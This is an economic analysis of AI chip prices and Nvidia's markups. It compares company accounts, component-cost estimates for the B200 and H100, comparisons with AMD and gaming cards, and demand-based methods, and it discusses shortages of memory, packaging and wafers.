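Byrne and colleagues used only the prices from each chip's first year on sale, because they did not trust the later ones. Intel may have kept its list prices fixed while giving large customers growing discounts. Or customers may really have paid the list prices, in which case few would still have been buying the older chips. Nobody outside Intel knows which, but early prices are more reliable either way. The economist Kenneth Flamm doubted the hidden discounts, because he found that the relationship between Intel's list prices and prices on a retail website stayed the same after 2006. Byrne and colleagues reply that retail prices reveal little about what a large computer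 maker pays, and cite a report that Intel gave Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007.

| Index | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% a year | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, test scores, first-year prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, test scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical specifications, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

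The choice of quality measure mattered as much as the choice of index. The clock speed of Intel's chips stopped rising in the mid-2000s because they were overheating, and Intel improved performance in other ways, such as putting several processors on one chip. A regression on specifications missed much of that improvement. Series based on the peak speed of AI chips have the same weakness.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018) announced a hedonic model for desktop processors that included a performance test among its variables. Adams and Sawyer later tested several hedonic methods on simulated data with fixed prices. A simple regression of the kind the Bureau uses worked best in small samples because its results varied least, though it can be more biased than more elaborate versions. Their samples had roughly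 a hundred processors, so Epoch AI's 24 AI chips are probably too few for a regression to show much.

AI service prices show the same gap between methods. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the hedonic price of running AI models of a given capability falls by about 70% a year. The matched-model index falls by 14%, or rises by about 11% when models are weighted by usage, because developers release better models but rarely cut the prices of existing ones.

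Performance per dollar is a simple hedonic measure in which price rises in proportion to performance, so *b* equals 1. For Intel's processors, *b* was usually above 2. In the later years, a processor with a 10% higher score cost 20% to 30% more, since a buyer could not combine two slow processors into a fast one. AI work divides across many chips much more easily, so *b* = 1 is a more reasonable assumption for AI chips.

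None of these methods removes the markup. Hedonic regression adjusts prices for quality, but the adjusted price still includes the seller's margin. Removing the margin requires cost data.

### Nvidia's margins and the flat stretch of 2023–24

Nvidia's margin rose steeply during most of the flat stretch in Epoch AI's series, from early 2023 to the middle of 2024. The table matches each Nvidia fiscal quarter to the calendar quarter it overlaps most.

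| Nvidia quarter ending | Gross margin | Markup | Performance per dollar (H100 in late 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 66.8% | 3.0 | 0.92 |
| July 2023 | 71.2% | 3.5 | 0.87 |
| January 2024 | 76.7% | 4.3 | 0.89 |
| April 2024 | 78.9% | 4.7 | 0.94 |
| July 2024 | 75.7% | 4.1 | 0.98 |
| October 2024 | 74.6% | 3.9 | 1.03 |
| January 2025 | 73.0% | 3.7 | 1.29 |
| July 2025 | 72.4% | 3.6 | 1.96 |
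| October 2025 | 73.4% | 3.8 | 2.27 |

The margins are for the whole company and come from Nvidia's results, including a release that TelecomTV reprinted in May 2024 and later ones from Nvidia. The margins up to July 2024 exclude some accounting items, such as stock-based compensation, while later ones include them. In the one quarter with both figures, the two differ by less than a percentage point.

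In the table, the markup rose by 57% between April 2023 and April 2024, while performance per dollar rose by 3%. If these figures are taken at face value, the identity implies that performance per dollar of cost grew by about 62% and that Nvidia kept almost all of the gain.

That explanation is hard to believe, because most of the spending was on the same chip, the H100, throughout. Epoch AI assumes that the H100's price fell from $30,000 to $28,000. For Nvidia's markup on it to rise from 3.0 to 4.7, the production cost would have had to drop by about 40% in a year.

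Part of the rise in Nvidia's margin came from a change in what it sold. Nvidia (2024) reported data-centre revenue of $22.6 billion out of a total of $26.0 billion in the quarter to April 2024, compared with about $4.3 billion out of $7.2 billion a year earlier. The data-centre share of revenue therefore rose from 60% to 87%. If Nvidia had earned constant margins of 85% on data-centre products and 40% on everything else, mainly chips for games, this shift alone would have produced the whole rise. The real gap between the two margins was probably narrower, so the shift probably explains much of the rise but not all of it.

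Nvidia may also have set a higher markup on the H100 than on the A100, the chip it replaced. At 2023 prices, the H100 gave buyers only about 27% more computation per dollar. If its markup was higher, computation per dollar of Nvidia's cost improved by more than 27%. Spending moved from the A100 to the H100 during 2023, so a difference in markups would have raised Nvidia's margin at about the time it rose. Checking this would take separate cost figures for the two chips.

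The comparison therefore shows that a rising markup could have hidden a lot of technical progress in 2023, but not how much it did hide. A simpler explanation for the flat stretch is that no new generation of Nvidia chips was on sale in volume.

The data are more informative about the jump that followed. From April 2024 to October 2025, performance per dollar rose 2.4-fold, while Nvidia's markup fell from 4.7 to 3.8. Even if that fall applied fully to AI chips, it would explain only about a quarter of the gain on a log scale. Most of the rest came from Blackwell's higher rated speed relative to its cost, including its unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic.

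The markup rose by a quarter over the period in the table, because the early increase was larger than the later fall. Correcting for that would raise average growth in performance per dollar from about 44% to 57% a year. The correction assumes that the company's overall margin tracks its margin on AI chips, which is doubtful because its product mix changed.

### Average cost, marginal cost and technology

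Market power concerns the gap between price and marginal cost, but company accounts give average cost, and the two costs can differ widely.

MicroDesign Resources' cost estimates for Intel included wear on the factory's equipment and part of the building. Making one more chip in a factory with spare capacity adds little to either, so Intel's marginal cost was lower than the estimates and its markup was higher. Nvidia pays TSMC for each wafer, so its average and marginal costs are probably closer together. But TSMC's wafer price covers the cost of its factories, so part of Nvidia's marginal cost is a fixed cost for the industry. If suppliers are at full capacity, an extra chip may not be available at the average cost.

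Gross margin ignores research and development, so a high markup may be partly a normal return on designing the chip. But if research is counted as a cost, the cost per chip falls whenever sales rise. Nvidia's operating expenses, mostly research, fell from 24% of revenue in the quarter to April 2023 to 10% a year later. Its markup over all operating costs nearly doubled, from 1.7 to 3.3, while its markup over production cost alone rose 57%. The table for 1988 to 2004 also counts research as a cost, and on that basis Intel's costs fell more slowly after 2001. Intel's own figures leave research out and show no such slowdown, so using them would attribute more of the change in Intel's prices to its markup.

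Even a perfect cost series would not be a pure measure of technology, because Nvidia's costs include its suppliers' margins. For a component such as memory, the identity continues down the supply chain:

*price per unit of performance = Nvidia's markup × supplier's markup × supplier's cost per unit of performance*

Epoch AI's cost estimate for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, uses the market prices of the parts. If a memory maker doubles its margin, the estimate goes up, and the calculation would count that as a technical setback. This is a practical concern because a Federal Reserve (2026) staff note describes high-bandwidth memory as a binding constraint and uses Korean export prices for chips to track its cost. The official US price index for computers, in FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index*, rose by 5% in the year to early 2026. The index covers all kinds of computers, so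 it is weak evidence about AI chips, but its rise doesn't mean that computer technology got worse.

Costs also fall as a manufacturer gets better at making the same design. Epoch AI assumes that between 40% and 70% of the B200's processor dies work. A working die costs 43% less at a 70% yield than at a 40% yield, with the same design and machines. New generations therefore start with high costs, and margins often dip when they arrive. Nvidia's gross margin fell from 74.6% to 73.0% in the quarter when Blackwell sales rose sharply.

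Nvidia is now introducing its next generation, Vera Rubin, and expects its gross margin to dip again. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026 and a company forecast of 71% to 72% for the next. The markup would fall from about 4.0 to 3.5 times production cost. If that fall came entirely from price cuts, buyers would get 13% more performance per dollar, but if it came from a 13% rise in production costs with prices unchanged, they would gain nothing.

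## How large the markup is and how it is estimated

The markup of about 4 comes from Nvidia's company accounts, which cover gaming cards, network equipment and cancelled orders as well as AI chips. Analysts who add up the cost of a single chip's components get higher markups, about 5 or 6 for a Blackwell GPU and 7 to 9 for the H100. Comparisons with AMD's chips and Nvidia's gaming cards also suggest a high markup, but only relative to the markups on those products. Econometric methods could in principle give better estimates, but they need data that chip sellers keep private.

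### Company accounts

Nvidia's gross margin is the best-documented figure because it comes from audited accounts. The costs deducted from revenue include wafers, packaging, testing, memory, circuit boards, tariffs and shipping, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). They also include manufacturing support staff, warranty repairs and write-downs of stock that Nvidia does not expect to sell. A few items have little to do with making chips, such as the declining book value of technology from companies Nvidia bought. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* puts these at less than 1% of the total.

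The table covers the past decade. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January.

| Period | Gross margin | Markup | Data-centre share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2017 | 58.8% | 2.4 | 12% |
| Year to January 2018 | 59.9% | 2.5 | 20% |
| Year to January 2019 | 61.2% | 2.6 | 25% |
| Year to January 2020 | 62.0% | 2.6 | 27% |
| Year to January 2021 | 62.3% | 2.7 | 40% |
| Year to January 2022 | 64.9% | 2.8 | 39% |
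| Year to January 2023 | 56.9% | 2.3 | 56% |
| Year to January 2024 | 72.7% | 3.7 | 78% |
| Year to January 2025 | 75.0% | 4.0 | 88% |
| Year to January 2026 | 71.1% | 3.5 | 90% |
| February to October 2026 | 74.9% | 4.0 | 93% |

The margin rose slowly while gaming was Nvidia's largest business. It fell in the year to January 2023, when demand for gaming cards dropped and Nvidia wrote down unsold stock, then rose by 18 points in two years. The shift in sales towards data-centre products probably explains much of that rise, though Morningstar took the 75% margin in the quarter to October 2023 as evidence of pricing power because it beat Nvidia's forecast of 72.5%. The margin has barely moved in 2026, and Nvidia reported 74.8% for the quarter to October.

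A one-off charge can distort a markup estimated from gross margin. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed. Its gross margin for the quarter was about 61%, which implies a markup of 2.6. Nvidia calculated that the margin would have been 71.3% without the charge, which implies a markup of 3.5. The charge had nothing to do with the price of the chips Nvidia did sell.

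Smaller write-downs happen every year. After subtracting gains from selling stock Nvidia had already written down, they reduced the margin by 2.3 percentage points in the year to January 2025 and 2.6 points the year after. Nvidia attributes the margin's fall from 75.0% to 71.1% to the H20 charge and a shift in sales from eight-GPU boards to complete data-centre systems. Since write-downs reduced the margin by almost as much in the earlier year, the shift to complete systems probably explains most of the fall.

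The gross margin on AI chips can be estimated from Nvidia's accounts, which do not report it directly. Nvidia reports revenue and operating income for two segments: Compute & Networking, which includes the data-centre business, and Graphics. In the quarter to July 2026, Graphics had $7.9 billion of revenue and $3.9 billion of operating income (Nvidia, 2026). Operating income is what remains after production costs and overheads, so the segment's gross profit must lie between those two numbers. Subtracting it from the company's gross profit of $72.1 billion leaves $64.2 billion to $68.2 billion for Compute & Networking. That segment had revenue of $88.3 billion, so its gross margin was between 73% and 77%.

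*Nvidia postQ* (Kyal, 2026) gives a gross margin of 58.5% for gaming in the same quarter, using data that the research firm Visible Alpha collects from brokers. If the whole Graphics segment had that margin, Compute & Networking had a margin of about 76.5%, or a markup of 4.3.

All these margins use Nvidia's invoice prices, which don't reflect the help some customers now get. Nvidia has promised to buy up to $36 billion of computing time from cloud firms that purchase its hardware, if they cannot sell it to anyone else. This promise works like a discount but does not reduce Nvidia's revenue at the time of sale, so the effective markup on those sales is probably lower than its accounts suggest.

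### Adding up the parts of a B200

A bill of materials estimates a chip's cost by adding up the costs of its components. The most detailed public example for an AI chip is Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The estimate covers one Blackwell GPU module and excludes the rest of the server.

| Component | Estimated cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
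| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 192 GB at $14 to $17 per GB |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue, spread over all Blackwell GPUs |
| Packaging failures | $1,000 | 65% to 95% of packages work |
| Two processor dies | $900 | $17,000 per wafer; 40% to 70% of dies work |
| Other parts, assembly and testing | about $500 | Power delivery and circuit board |
| Total | $6,400 | |

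The cost of the processor dies is easy to check. A standard wafer has room for about 64 dies of 800 square millimetres. If 60% of them work, TSMC gets about 39 good dies from a $17,000 wafer, or roughly $440 each. The B200 uses two, so its processor dies account for less than 15% of its production cost.

Packaging cost is harder to estimate because TSMC does not publish what it charges Nvidia. Epoch AI starts with TSMC's total revenue from advanced packaging and assumes that 70% to 85% of it comes from CoWoS. No public source gives Nvidia's share of the CoWoS revenue, so Epoch AI bases it on Nvidia's estimated 63% to 70% share of CoWoS capacity. It raises Nvidia's share of the revenue by up to 30%, because Blackwell packages are large and complex, and divides the resulting revenue among 4.5 million to 5 million Blackwell GPUs.

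If packaging fails, TSMC cannot recover the dies or the memory, so each working module has to carry part of the cost of the failures:

*cost = (dies + memory) ÷ packaging yield + packaging + other parts*

The dies and memory together cost $3,800. At a yield of 80%, the cost per working module is $3,800 ÷ 0.8 = $4,750, so failures add $950. Epoch AI's range for the cost of failures, $420 to $1,700, corresponds to yields of about 90% and 69%.

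To combine these uncertainties, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each input from its plausible range and adds up the cost. This gave a range of $5,700 to $7,300. The range is this narrow because an unfavourable value for one input is usually offset by a better value for another. If memory prices, die yields and packaging yields were all at the unfavourable ends of their ranges, and other costs stayed the same, a B200 would cost about $8,600 to make. At the favourable ends, it would cost about $5,200.

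Epoch AI cites selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000. At a cost of $6,400, these imply a gross margin of 79% to 84% and a markup of 4.7 to 6.3. Including the uncertainty in cost widens the markup range to 4.1 to 7.0. The price adds slightly more uncertainty than the cost, even though the modelling covered only the cost.

The estimate also goes out of date quickly. If the price of high-bandwidth memory doubled, the cost of a B200 would rise to about $10,000, including the more expensive memory lost in failed packages. At a price of $35,000, the margin would fall from 82% to 71%. Kyal reports that Nvidia's management has warned of pressure on margins from rising memory costs.

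### The $3,320 H100

The best-known cost estimate for an AI chip is $3,320 for the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Makes Nearly 1,000% Profit on H100 GPUs* took the number from a social media post by *Barron's* writer Tae Kim, who attributed it to the financial firm Raymond James. Tom's Hardware could not tell how detailed the analysis was. At the street price it quoted, $25,000 to $30,000, the markup (price divided by cost) would be between 7.5 and 9.0. That is a profit of about 650% to 800% over cost, so the headline's figure is too high.

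People now cite the cost estimate with more confidence than its source justifies. *The Tax You’re Paying on a Chip You Never Bought* (2026) attributes a cost "near $3,300" to a "widely-cited teardown" and calculates a margin of 88%. A teardown involves taking a product apart and pricing its components, but Tom's Hardware described only an estimate from a financial firm.

The figure is still plausible. The H100 has one large processor die and 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory. Under Epoch AI's assumptions for the B200, these would cost about $2,050, including losses from failed packages. Adding $500 for other parts, and between half and all of the B200's packaging cost, gives a total of $3,100 to $3,600. This check is rough because it applies Blackwell-period prices to an older chip.

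Using the two cost estimates together is riskier. The B200 is rated at about 2.3 times the speed of the H100, and the estimates imply that it costs 1.9 times as much to make, so performance per dollar of production cost would have risen by only 18%. But a buyer paying $35,000 for a B200 instead of $26,000 for an H100 got about 70% more performance per dollar. On these numbers, more than two-thirds of the buyer's gain came from a lower markup. This conflicts with Nvidia's company accounts, where the falling margin could explain only about a quarter of the gain in performance per dollar between April 2024 and October 2025.

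The disagreement depends on a difference of about $1,200 in the H100's production cost. If the chip cost $4,500 to make, perhaps because the Raymond James estimate left out failed packages or some of the testing, performance per dollar of cost rose by about 60% and the markup hardly changed. Without knowing which costs an estimate includes, we can tell that the H100's markup was high, but not how the markup changed between generations, which is what a forecaster needs. Measuring that change would require estimating both chips' costs with the same method.

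### Why the chip margin is higher than the company margin

Epoch AI's cost estimate implies a gross margin of 82% for the B200 at a price of $35,000. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin was 75.0% in the quarter to July 2026. Most of this gap has ordinary explanations.

| Products covered | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| Whole company, quarter to July 2026 | 75.0% |
| Whole company, without write-downs | 75.8% |
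| Compute & Networking, without write-downs | about 77.4% |
| B200 module alone, at $35,000 | about 82% |

The third row assumes that gaming's 58.5% margin applies to all of Graphics and that all the write-downs were in the other segment. The remaining gap of four or five points probably comes from the equipment that Nvidia sells with its GPUs. Epoch AI notes that most Blackwell revenue comes from servers and racks, whose other components probably have lower margins. Networking alone made up a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to April 2026 ($14.8 billion, compared with $60.4 billion from computing products), up from 11% in the year to January 2025.

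Nvidia does not publish the share of the segment's revenue that comes from GPU modules. If it is three-quarters, which is a guess, and the modules have a margin of 82%, the rest of the segment would need a margin of about 64% to produce the 77.4% in the table. That would be high for processors, cables and circuit boards, but not for a company that also dominates the GPUs they connect to.

The right margin to use depends on the price it is applied to. Epoch AI's series of chips sold uses the prices of single chips, so the chip-level margin fits it better. The company margin fits what a data centre pays for a whole rack. If Nvidia keeps selling more complete systems, its company margin could fall without any cut to the markup on its GPUs.

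### Comparing Nvidia's prices with those of similar products

Comparing Nvidia's prices with AMD's gives the ratio of their markups, without any cost data, if their AI chips cost about the same to make per unit of computing speed. Epoch AI's sales estimates for the third quarter of 2024 imply that a dollar spent on AMD's chips bought about three times as much peak computing speed as a dollar spent on Nvidia's. Under that assumption, Nvidia's markup was about three times AMD's. AMD's company-wide gross margin was around 50% that year, a markup of 2, which would give Nvidia a markup of about 6.

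That is close to the estimate for the B200, but this may be a coincidence. AMD's AI chips were new and probably earned less than its other products. Peak speed also overstates their performance relative to Nvidia's chips, because AMD's software has often kept them further below their rated performance. Part of the price gap therefore reflects Nvidia's better product. But high Nvidia prices can let AMD charge more, in which case the gap understates Nvidia's markup.

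CUDA, Nvidia's software toolkit, makes the comparison harder to interpret because buyers might pay the same premium for different reasons. A company with no existing code might pay extra for a GPU with CUDA because its engineers will finish sooner, which is a difference in quality. A company with years of CUDA code might pay that premium to avoid rewriting it, which is a switching cost and a source of market power.

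Comparing the H100 with Nvidia's gaming cards avoids some of these problems, because the gaming cards run CUDA too. The RTX 4090 came out at $1,599 in 2022, while the H100 sold for $25,000 or more, about sixteen times the price for roughly three times the speed. Some AI forecasters attribute most of this gap to price discrimination, in which Nvidia charges data centres a higher markup than gamers because data centres will pay far more.

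The strongest evidence for this view is that Nvidia's licence terms forbid customers from using gaming cards with CUDA in data centres. Price discrimination works only if customers charged high prices cannot buy the cheaper version, and the restriction has no other obvious purpose.

But the H100 also costs more to make. It has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory and needs advanced packaging, while the RTX 4090 has 24 GB of ordinary graphics memory and does not. At the 58.5% gaming margin, the RTX 4090 would cost about $660 to make, a fifth of the H100's estimated $3,320. The sixteenfold price gap would then combine a fivefold gap in cost with a threefold gap in markup, with cost accounting for about 60% of the price gap on a log scale. This split is rough because it uses a gaming margin from 2026 and ignores the share of the retail price that goes to card makers and shops.

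Some of the threefold gap in markup may not be price discrimination either, because economists usually reserve that term for different markups on versions of nearly the same product. Training a large model requires very fast connections between GPUs, which the H100 has and gaming cards lack, so a gaming card is a poor substitute for an H100 in a large cluster. The two are closer substitutes when running small models on a single GPU, so the argument for price discrimination is stronger there.

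### Estimating markups from market data

Economists often estimate markups without any cost data. Atalay, Frost and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Demand and Markups*, used what they call the standard microeconomic method on 72 product markets. It starts by estimating demand, meaning how buyers respond to prices, and then works out what markup a profit-maximising seller would choose. For a seller with one product, the rule is

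*price ÷ marginal cost = ε ÷ (ε − 1)*

where ε is the percentage of sales the seller would lose by raising its price by 1%. If ε is 5, the best markup is 1.25. A markup of 4 implies that ε is only 1.33, so a 10% price increase would cost Nvidia about 12% of its unit sales. That is a weak response for a product with several competitors.

Measuring ε takes a lot of data. *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences* (Döpper, MacKay and colleagues, 2024) uses detailed prices and quantities for more than 100 categories of consumer products. Researchers also need prices to change for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a rise in one seller's costs. Otherwise, a popular chip that sells well at a high price will make it seem that buyers do not care about price. *Empirical Models of Demand and Supply in Differentiated Products Industries* (Gandhi and Nevo, 2021) reviews the methods for handling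 such problems.

These methods fit AI chips poorly. A few large customers negotiate prices in private, so bargaining matters more than it does in a supermarket. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia made 22% of its sales to one direct customer and 14% to another. Many direct customers are server makers, and Nvidia itself has to estimate which companies end up with its chips. There are only a few dozen chip models, and buyers time their purchases around the next generation.

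Changes in Nvidia's costs also have little effect on its prices. The company says that its prices generally do not follow short-term changes in its costs, and that it could not pass on any of the 25% US tariff on H200s bound for China. A seller that applied a fixed markup to its costs would have raised its price. Nvidia's forecast of a lower margin for the next quarter is also consistent with prices that do not rise in step with costs. Forecasters use a shortcut of multiplying the cost of an extra component by 4 to predict the price. This may work when Nvidia sets the price of a new chip, but it probably fails when costs change afterwards.

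Supply limits cause a further problem. The rule above assumes that a seller can make as many units as it wants. If it cannot, the rule becomes

*price × (1 − 1/ε) = marginal cost + λ*

where λ is the extra profit the seller could make if it had one more unit of capacity, which is the scarcity rent. Suppose a chip sells for $35,000 and costs $6,400 to make, and ε is 2. The left side is $17,500, so λ is $11,100. Of the $28,600 gap between price and cost, market power accounts for $17,500 and scarcity for $11,100. Accounts and component costs reveal only the $28,600. A reliable estimate of ε would split it, which is the main reason to want one. Nvidia says that it currently faces some supply constraints, so λ is probably above zero. If Nvidia deliberately charges less than the market would bear, to keep customers loyal, even this version of the rule fails.

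Another method uses production data. It takes the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more of an input and divides it by the share of revenue the firm spends on that input. For a company that owns no factories, this adds little to the accounting estimate. Nvidia can make about 1% more chips by buying 1% more wafers, memory and packaging, and it spends about 25% of its revenue on these and its other production costs, so the markup is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, the same as the accounting figure. To improve on that, researchers would need to know how far output departs from this one-for-one rule, and there are too few chip designers to estimate it well. Most firms also report revenue but not prices, which makes it difficult to tell higher output from higher prices.

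No published study appears to have applied either method to AI chips. *The Duopoly Analysis of Graphics Card Market* (2020) models two rival sellers of graphics cards. Buyers prefer different cards, and each loses *cx*² by choosing one at a distance *x* from their ideal. In the textbook version, with the sellers at opposite ends of a line of length 1, each seller charges its marginal cost plus *c*. The markup therefore depends on how much buyers dislike switching, which is a reasonable description of CUDA's effect, but calculating it requires a measurement of *c*.

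There is closer work on neighbouring markets. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* models demand for AI models rather than the chips that run them. Each model's market share depends on its price and on its capability relative to the best available, and buyers can also choose a free-to-download model that sells at marginal cost. The same approach could be applied to chips by replacing capability with speed and the free-to-download model with AMD's chips or gaming cards. Economists have also estimated demand and markups for computers sold in Japan from 2006 to 2015. Prices there stopped falling in the later years, which the economists attributed to stalled technical progress rather than greater market power.

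### Whether research counts as a cost

Gross margin excludes research and development costs. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, production costs of about $29 billion, and operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which were mostly research and development. Its markup, the ratio of revenue to cost, was 4.0 over production costs alone and 3.0 over production costs and operating expenses combined.

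Whether a markup estimate should count research spending as a cost depends on what the estimate is for. Research spending does not change when Nvidia makes one more chip, so it should not affect how far Nvidia could cut prices next month if a strong rival appeared. Over several years it does matter, because a company that never recovers its research costs will stop designing new chips. At current sales volumes, production costs are about 25% of Nvidia's revenue and operating expenses another 8%, so Nvidia could cut its prices by two-thirds before it made an operating loss. Leaving out research would raise that to three-quarters. Counting research therefore makes a modest difference to forecasts of how much cheaper computation could get through lower margins.

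A competitor with a tenth of Nvidia's sales would have to spend 79% of its revenue to match Nvidia's operating expenses, leaving little to pay for the chips. As Nvidia's sales grow, its operating expenses take up a smaller share of revenue, which is partly why its markup over all operating costs nearly doubled in the year to April 2024.

A quarter's research spending is also a poor match for that quarter's sales, because most of it is for future chips. Nvidia spent about $21.6 billion on research and development in the two years to January 2025, when Blackwell was approaching or entering mass production. That is less than three weeks of revenue at the October 2026 sales rate, so counting Blackwell's own research as a cost would barely reduce its markup.

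Nvidia's research spending also pays for CUDA, which makes its chips more useful and makes switching to other chips more expensive. If all research spending were treated as a production cost, production costs would include some spending that protects Nvidia's market power.

Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) treats the markup differently because it is about measuring GDP. In its example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000, and the report counts the whole $30,000 difference as value that Nvidia adds by designing the chip. This makes sense for GDP, which includes profits whatever their source, but it does not separate the reward for good design from profits due to scarcity or to customers who cannot easily switch. The $10,000 is an illustration and should not be treated as an estimate of what an AI chip costs to make.

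### The estimates compared

Nvidia's accounts are the most reliable source for the level of its markup, and the B200 estimate is the best public evidence on the markup for a single chip.

| Estimate | Gross margin | Markup | What it covers | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's accounts, quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% | 4.0 | All products, including write-downs | High for the company; only a rough guide to AI chips |
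| Nvidia's segment results, quarter to July 2026 | 73% to 77%, probably about 76.5% | 3.7 to 4.4, probably about 4.3 | Data-centre chips, systems and networking | High for the range; the central figure relies on an outside estimate of gaming margins |
| B200 component costs | 76% to 86% | 4.1 to 7.0 | One GPU module, without research or systems | Moderate; the method is public, but memory prices have changed and selling prices are uncertain |
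| H100 cost of $3,320 | 87% to 89% | 7.5 to 9.0 | Unclear | Low; plausible, but with no published method |
| Comparison with AMD's chips, 2024 | None | About 3 times AMD's | Peak speed per dollar | Low; ignores differences in software and production cost |
| Comparison with the RTX 4090 | None | About 3 times the gaming card's | H100 against one gaming card | Low; relies on the H100 estimate and a later gaming margin |
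| Accounts with research included, quarter to October 2026 | 67% (operating margin) | 3.0 | All operating costs | High, but it measures long-run profitability rather than price over marginal cost |
| Demand or production estimates | None | None | AI chips | No published estimate appears to exist |

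## Shortages of memory, packaging and wafers

Since 2023 Nvidia's margin has probably reflected both market power and scarcity rent. Forecasters need to know how much comes from each, because new factories would remove only the scarcity rent. When a component runs short, its makers can also take some of the profit Nvidia would otherwise keep, as memory makers did in 2026.

### Pricing when output is fixed

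Next quarter's output of AI chips is almost fixed, so production cost has little influence on the price. The price settles at what the marginal buyer, the last one to get a chip, will pay. The difference between that price and marginal cost is the scarcity rent.

Suppose a chip costs $6,400 to make, nobody would buy it at $60,000, and each $5,000 cut in price increases demand by a million chips. The table compares many competing sellers with a single seller that chooses its most profitable price.

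| Manufacturing capacity | Competing sellers | Single seller |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million chips | 4 million sold at $40,000 | 4 million sold at $40,000 |
| 8 million chips | 8 million sold at $20,000 | 5.4 million sold at $33,200 |
| 12 million chips | 10.7 million sold at $6,400 | 5.4 million sold at $33,200 |

With plenty of capacity, the single seller would make 5.4 million chips. If factories can make only 4 million, it has no reason to hold any back, so the price is $40,000 and the gross margin is 84% with or without competition. No one could tell from the accounts whether the market was competitive. If capacity then doubles, the price falls by half under competition, but the single seller cuts it by only 17% and leaves a third of the capacity idle.

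The usual test for market power is therefore whether the seller holds back output, and Nvidia does not appear to. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia forecast that revenue would grow by about 70% in its 2028 fiscal year (February 2027 to January 2028). It called this a "supply-constrained outlook" and said that customers' forecasts implied growth of 100%. It expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that fiscal year. Nvidia would have no obvious reason to tell investors this if it had idle capacity.

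Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a dataset on the use of scarce manufacturing capacity, reports that AMD's stock of finished products rose from about $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion during 2025 and that one of its AI chips sold less well than expected. Epoch AI infers that some AMD accelerators were unsold, although it can only put their share of AMD's inventory somewhere between 15% and 70%, and export controls blocked some sales. If buyers had wanted any computing power they could get, AMD's chips would have sold out too, so unsold AMD chips at a time when Nvidia's were scarce suggest that part of Nvidia's price reflects a preference for Nvidia.

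Reuters reported that Nvidia also held about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Those chips contained enough high-bandwidth memory for roughly 500,000 B200s, at a time when memory was the scarcest component. Nvidia probably kept them to sell in China once the US government allowed it, not to keep prices high elsewhere, but either way other buyers had fewer chips to choose from.

### Which component ran short

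Epoch AI estimates how many chips the designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon each made, multiplies by the memory, packaging and wafers each chip needs, and divides by the world's supply of each. It adjusts for the delay of two months or more between using a component and selling the finished chip. The resulting shares show the shortage moving from packaging to memory.

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS packaging | Share of high-bandwidth memory |
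|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Early 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Late 2025 | 84% | 97% |

TSMC relieved the packaging shortage by expanding its CoWoS capacity from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Analysts expect 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026. In mid-2025, however, the version of CoWoS used for Blackwell was still in short supply, while the older version had spare capacity.

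Memory makers also expanded, and the HBM market grew from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Demand grew faster, mainly because each chip needed more HBM: a B300 has 288 GB, compared with 80 GB for an H100. US export restrictions that took effect in December 2024 cut Chinese buyers' share and left more for American designers. HBM made up 60% of the $52.1 billion that the four designers spent on chip components in 2025, while processor wafers made up 13%.

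These shares are rough. Epoch AI infers the size of the HBM market from suppliers' partial disclosures and market-share estimates, and it estimates CoWoS capacity by drawing straight lines between analysts' year-end figures. It is more confident in the annual totals than in any single quarter. The memory share for late 2025 depends heavily on assumptions about what was in Nvidia's inventory. The remainder is hard to interpret because it includes other designers' chips, idle capacity and errors.

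The share of a component that AI firms buy does not by itself show whether it is in short supply. The four designers used only about 10% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2025, and Apple alone probably used more of the newest type than all of them together. AI firms could have outbid most other customers, because at the prices and yields used to estimate the B200's cost, a $17,000 wafer produces about 19 B200s, which sell for about $680,000 in total.

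By 2026 wafers were also in short supply. *AI Value Capture*, a SemiAnalysis report published in May (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), found that Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Amazon's Annapurna and the Taiwanese designer MediaTek were competing for TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The report forecast that demand would exceed the process's full capacity in the second half of the year. Factories for DRAM, the standard memory chip, were running at over 90% of capacity. TSMC had been able to expand packaging fairly quickly, but wafers and memory need much larger and slower investments, so shortages of them could last longer.

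### Who gets the scarce supply

Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, and its share of CoWoS packaging rose from 53% to 59%. Its HBM purchases nearly tripled while the market doubled. Amazon's packaging share in the table is the four designers' combined 87% minus the shares of the other three.

| Designer | Share of CoWoS, 2025 | Share of HBM, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
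| Nvidia | 59% | 69% |
| Google | 13% | 8% |
| AMD | 9% | 7% |
| Amazon | 7% | 6% |
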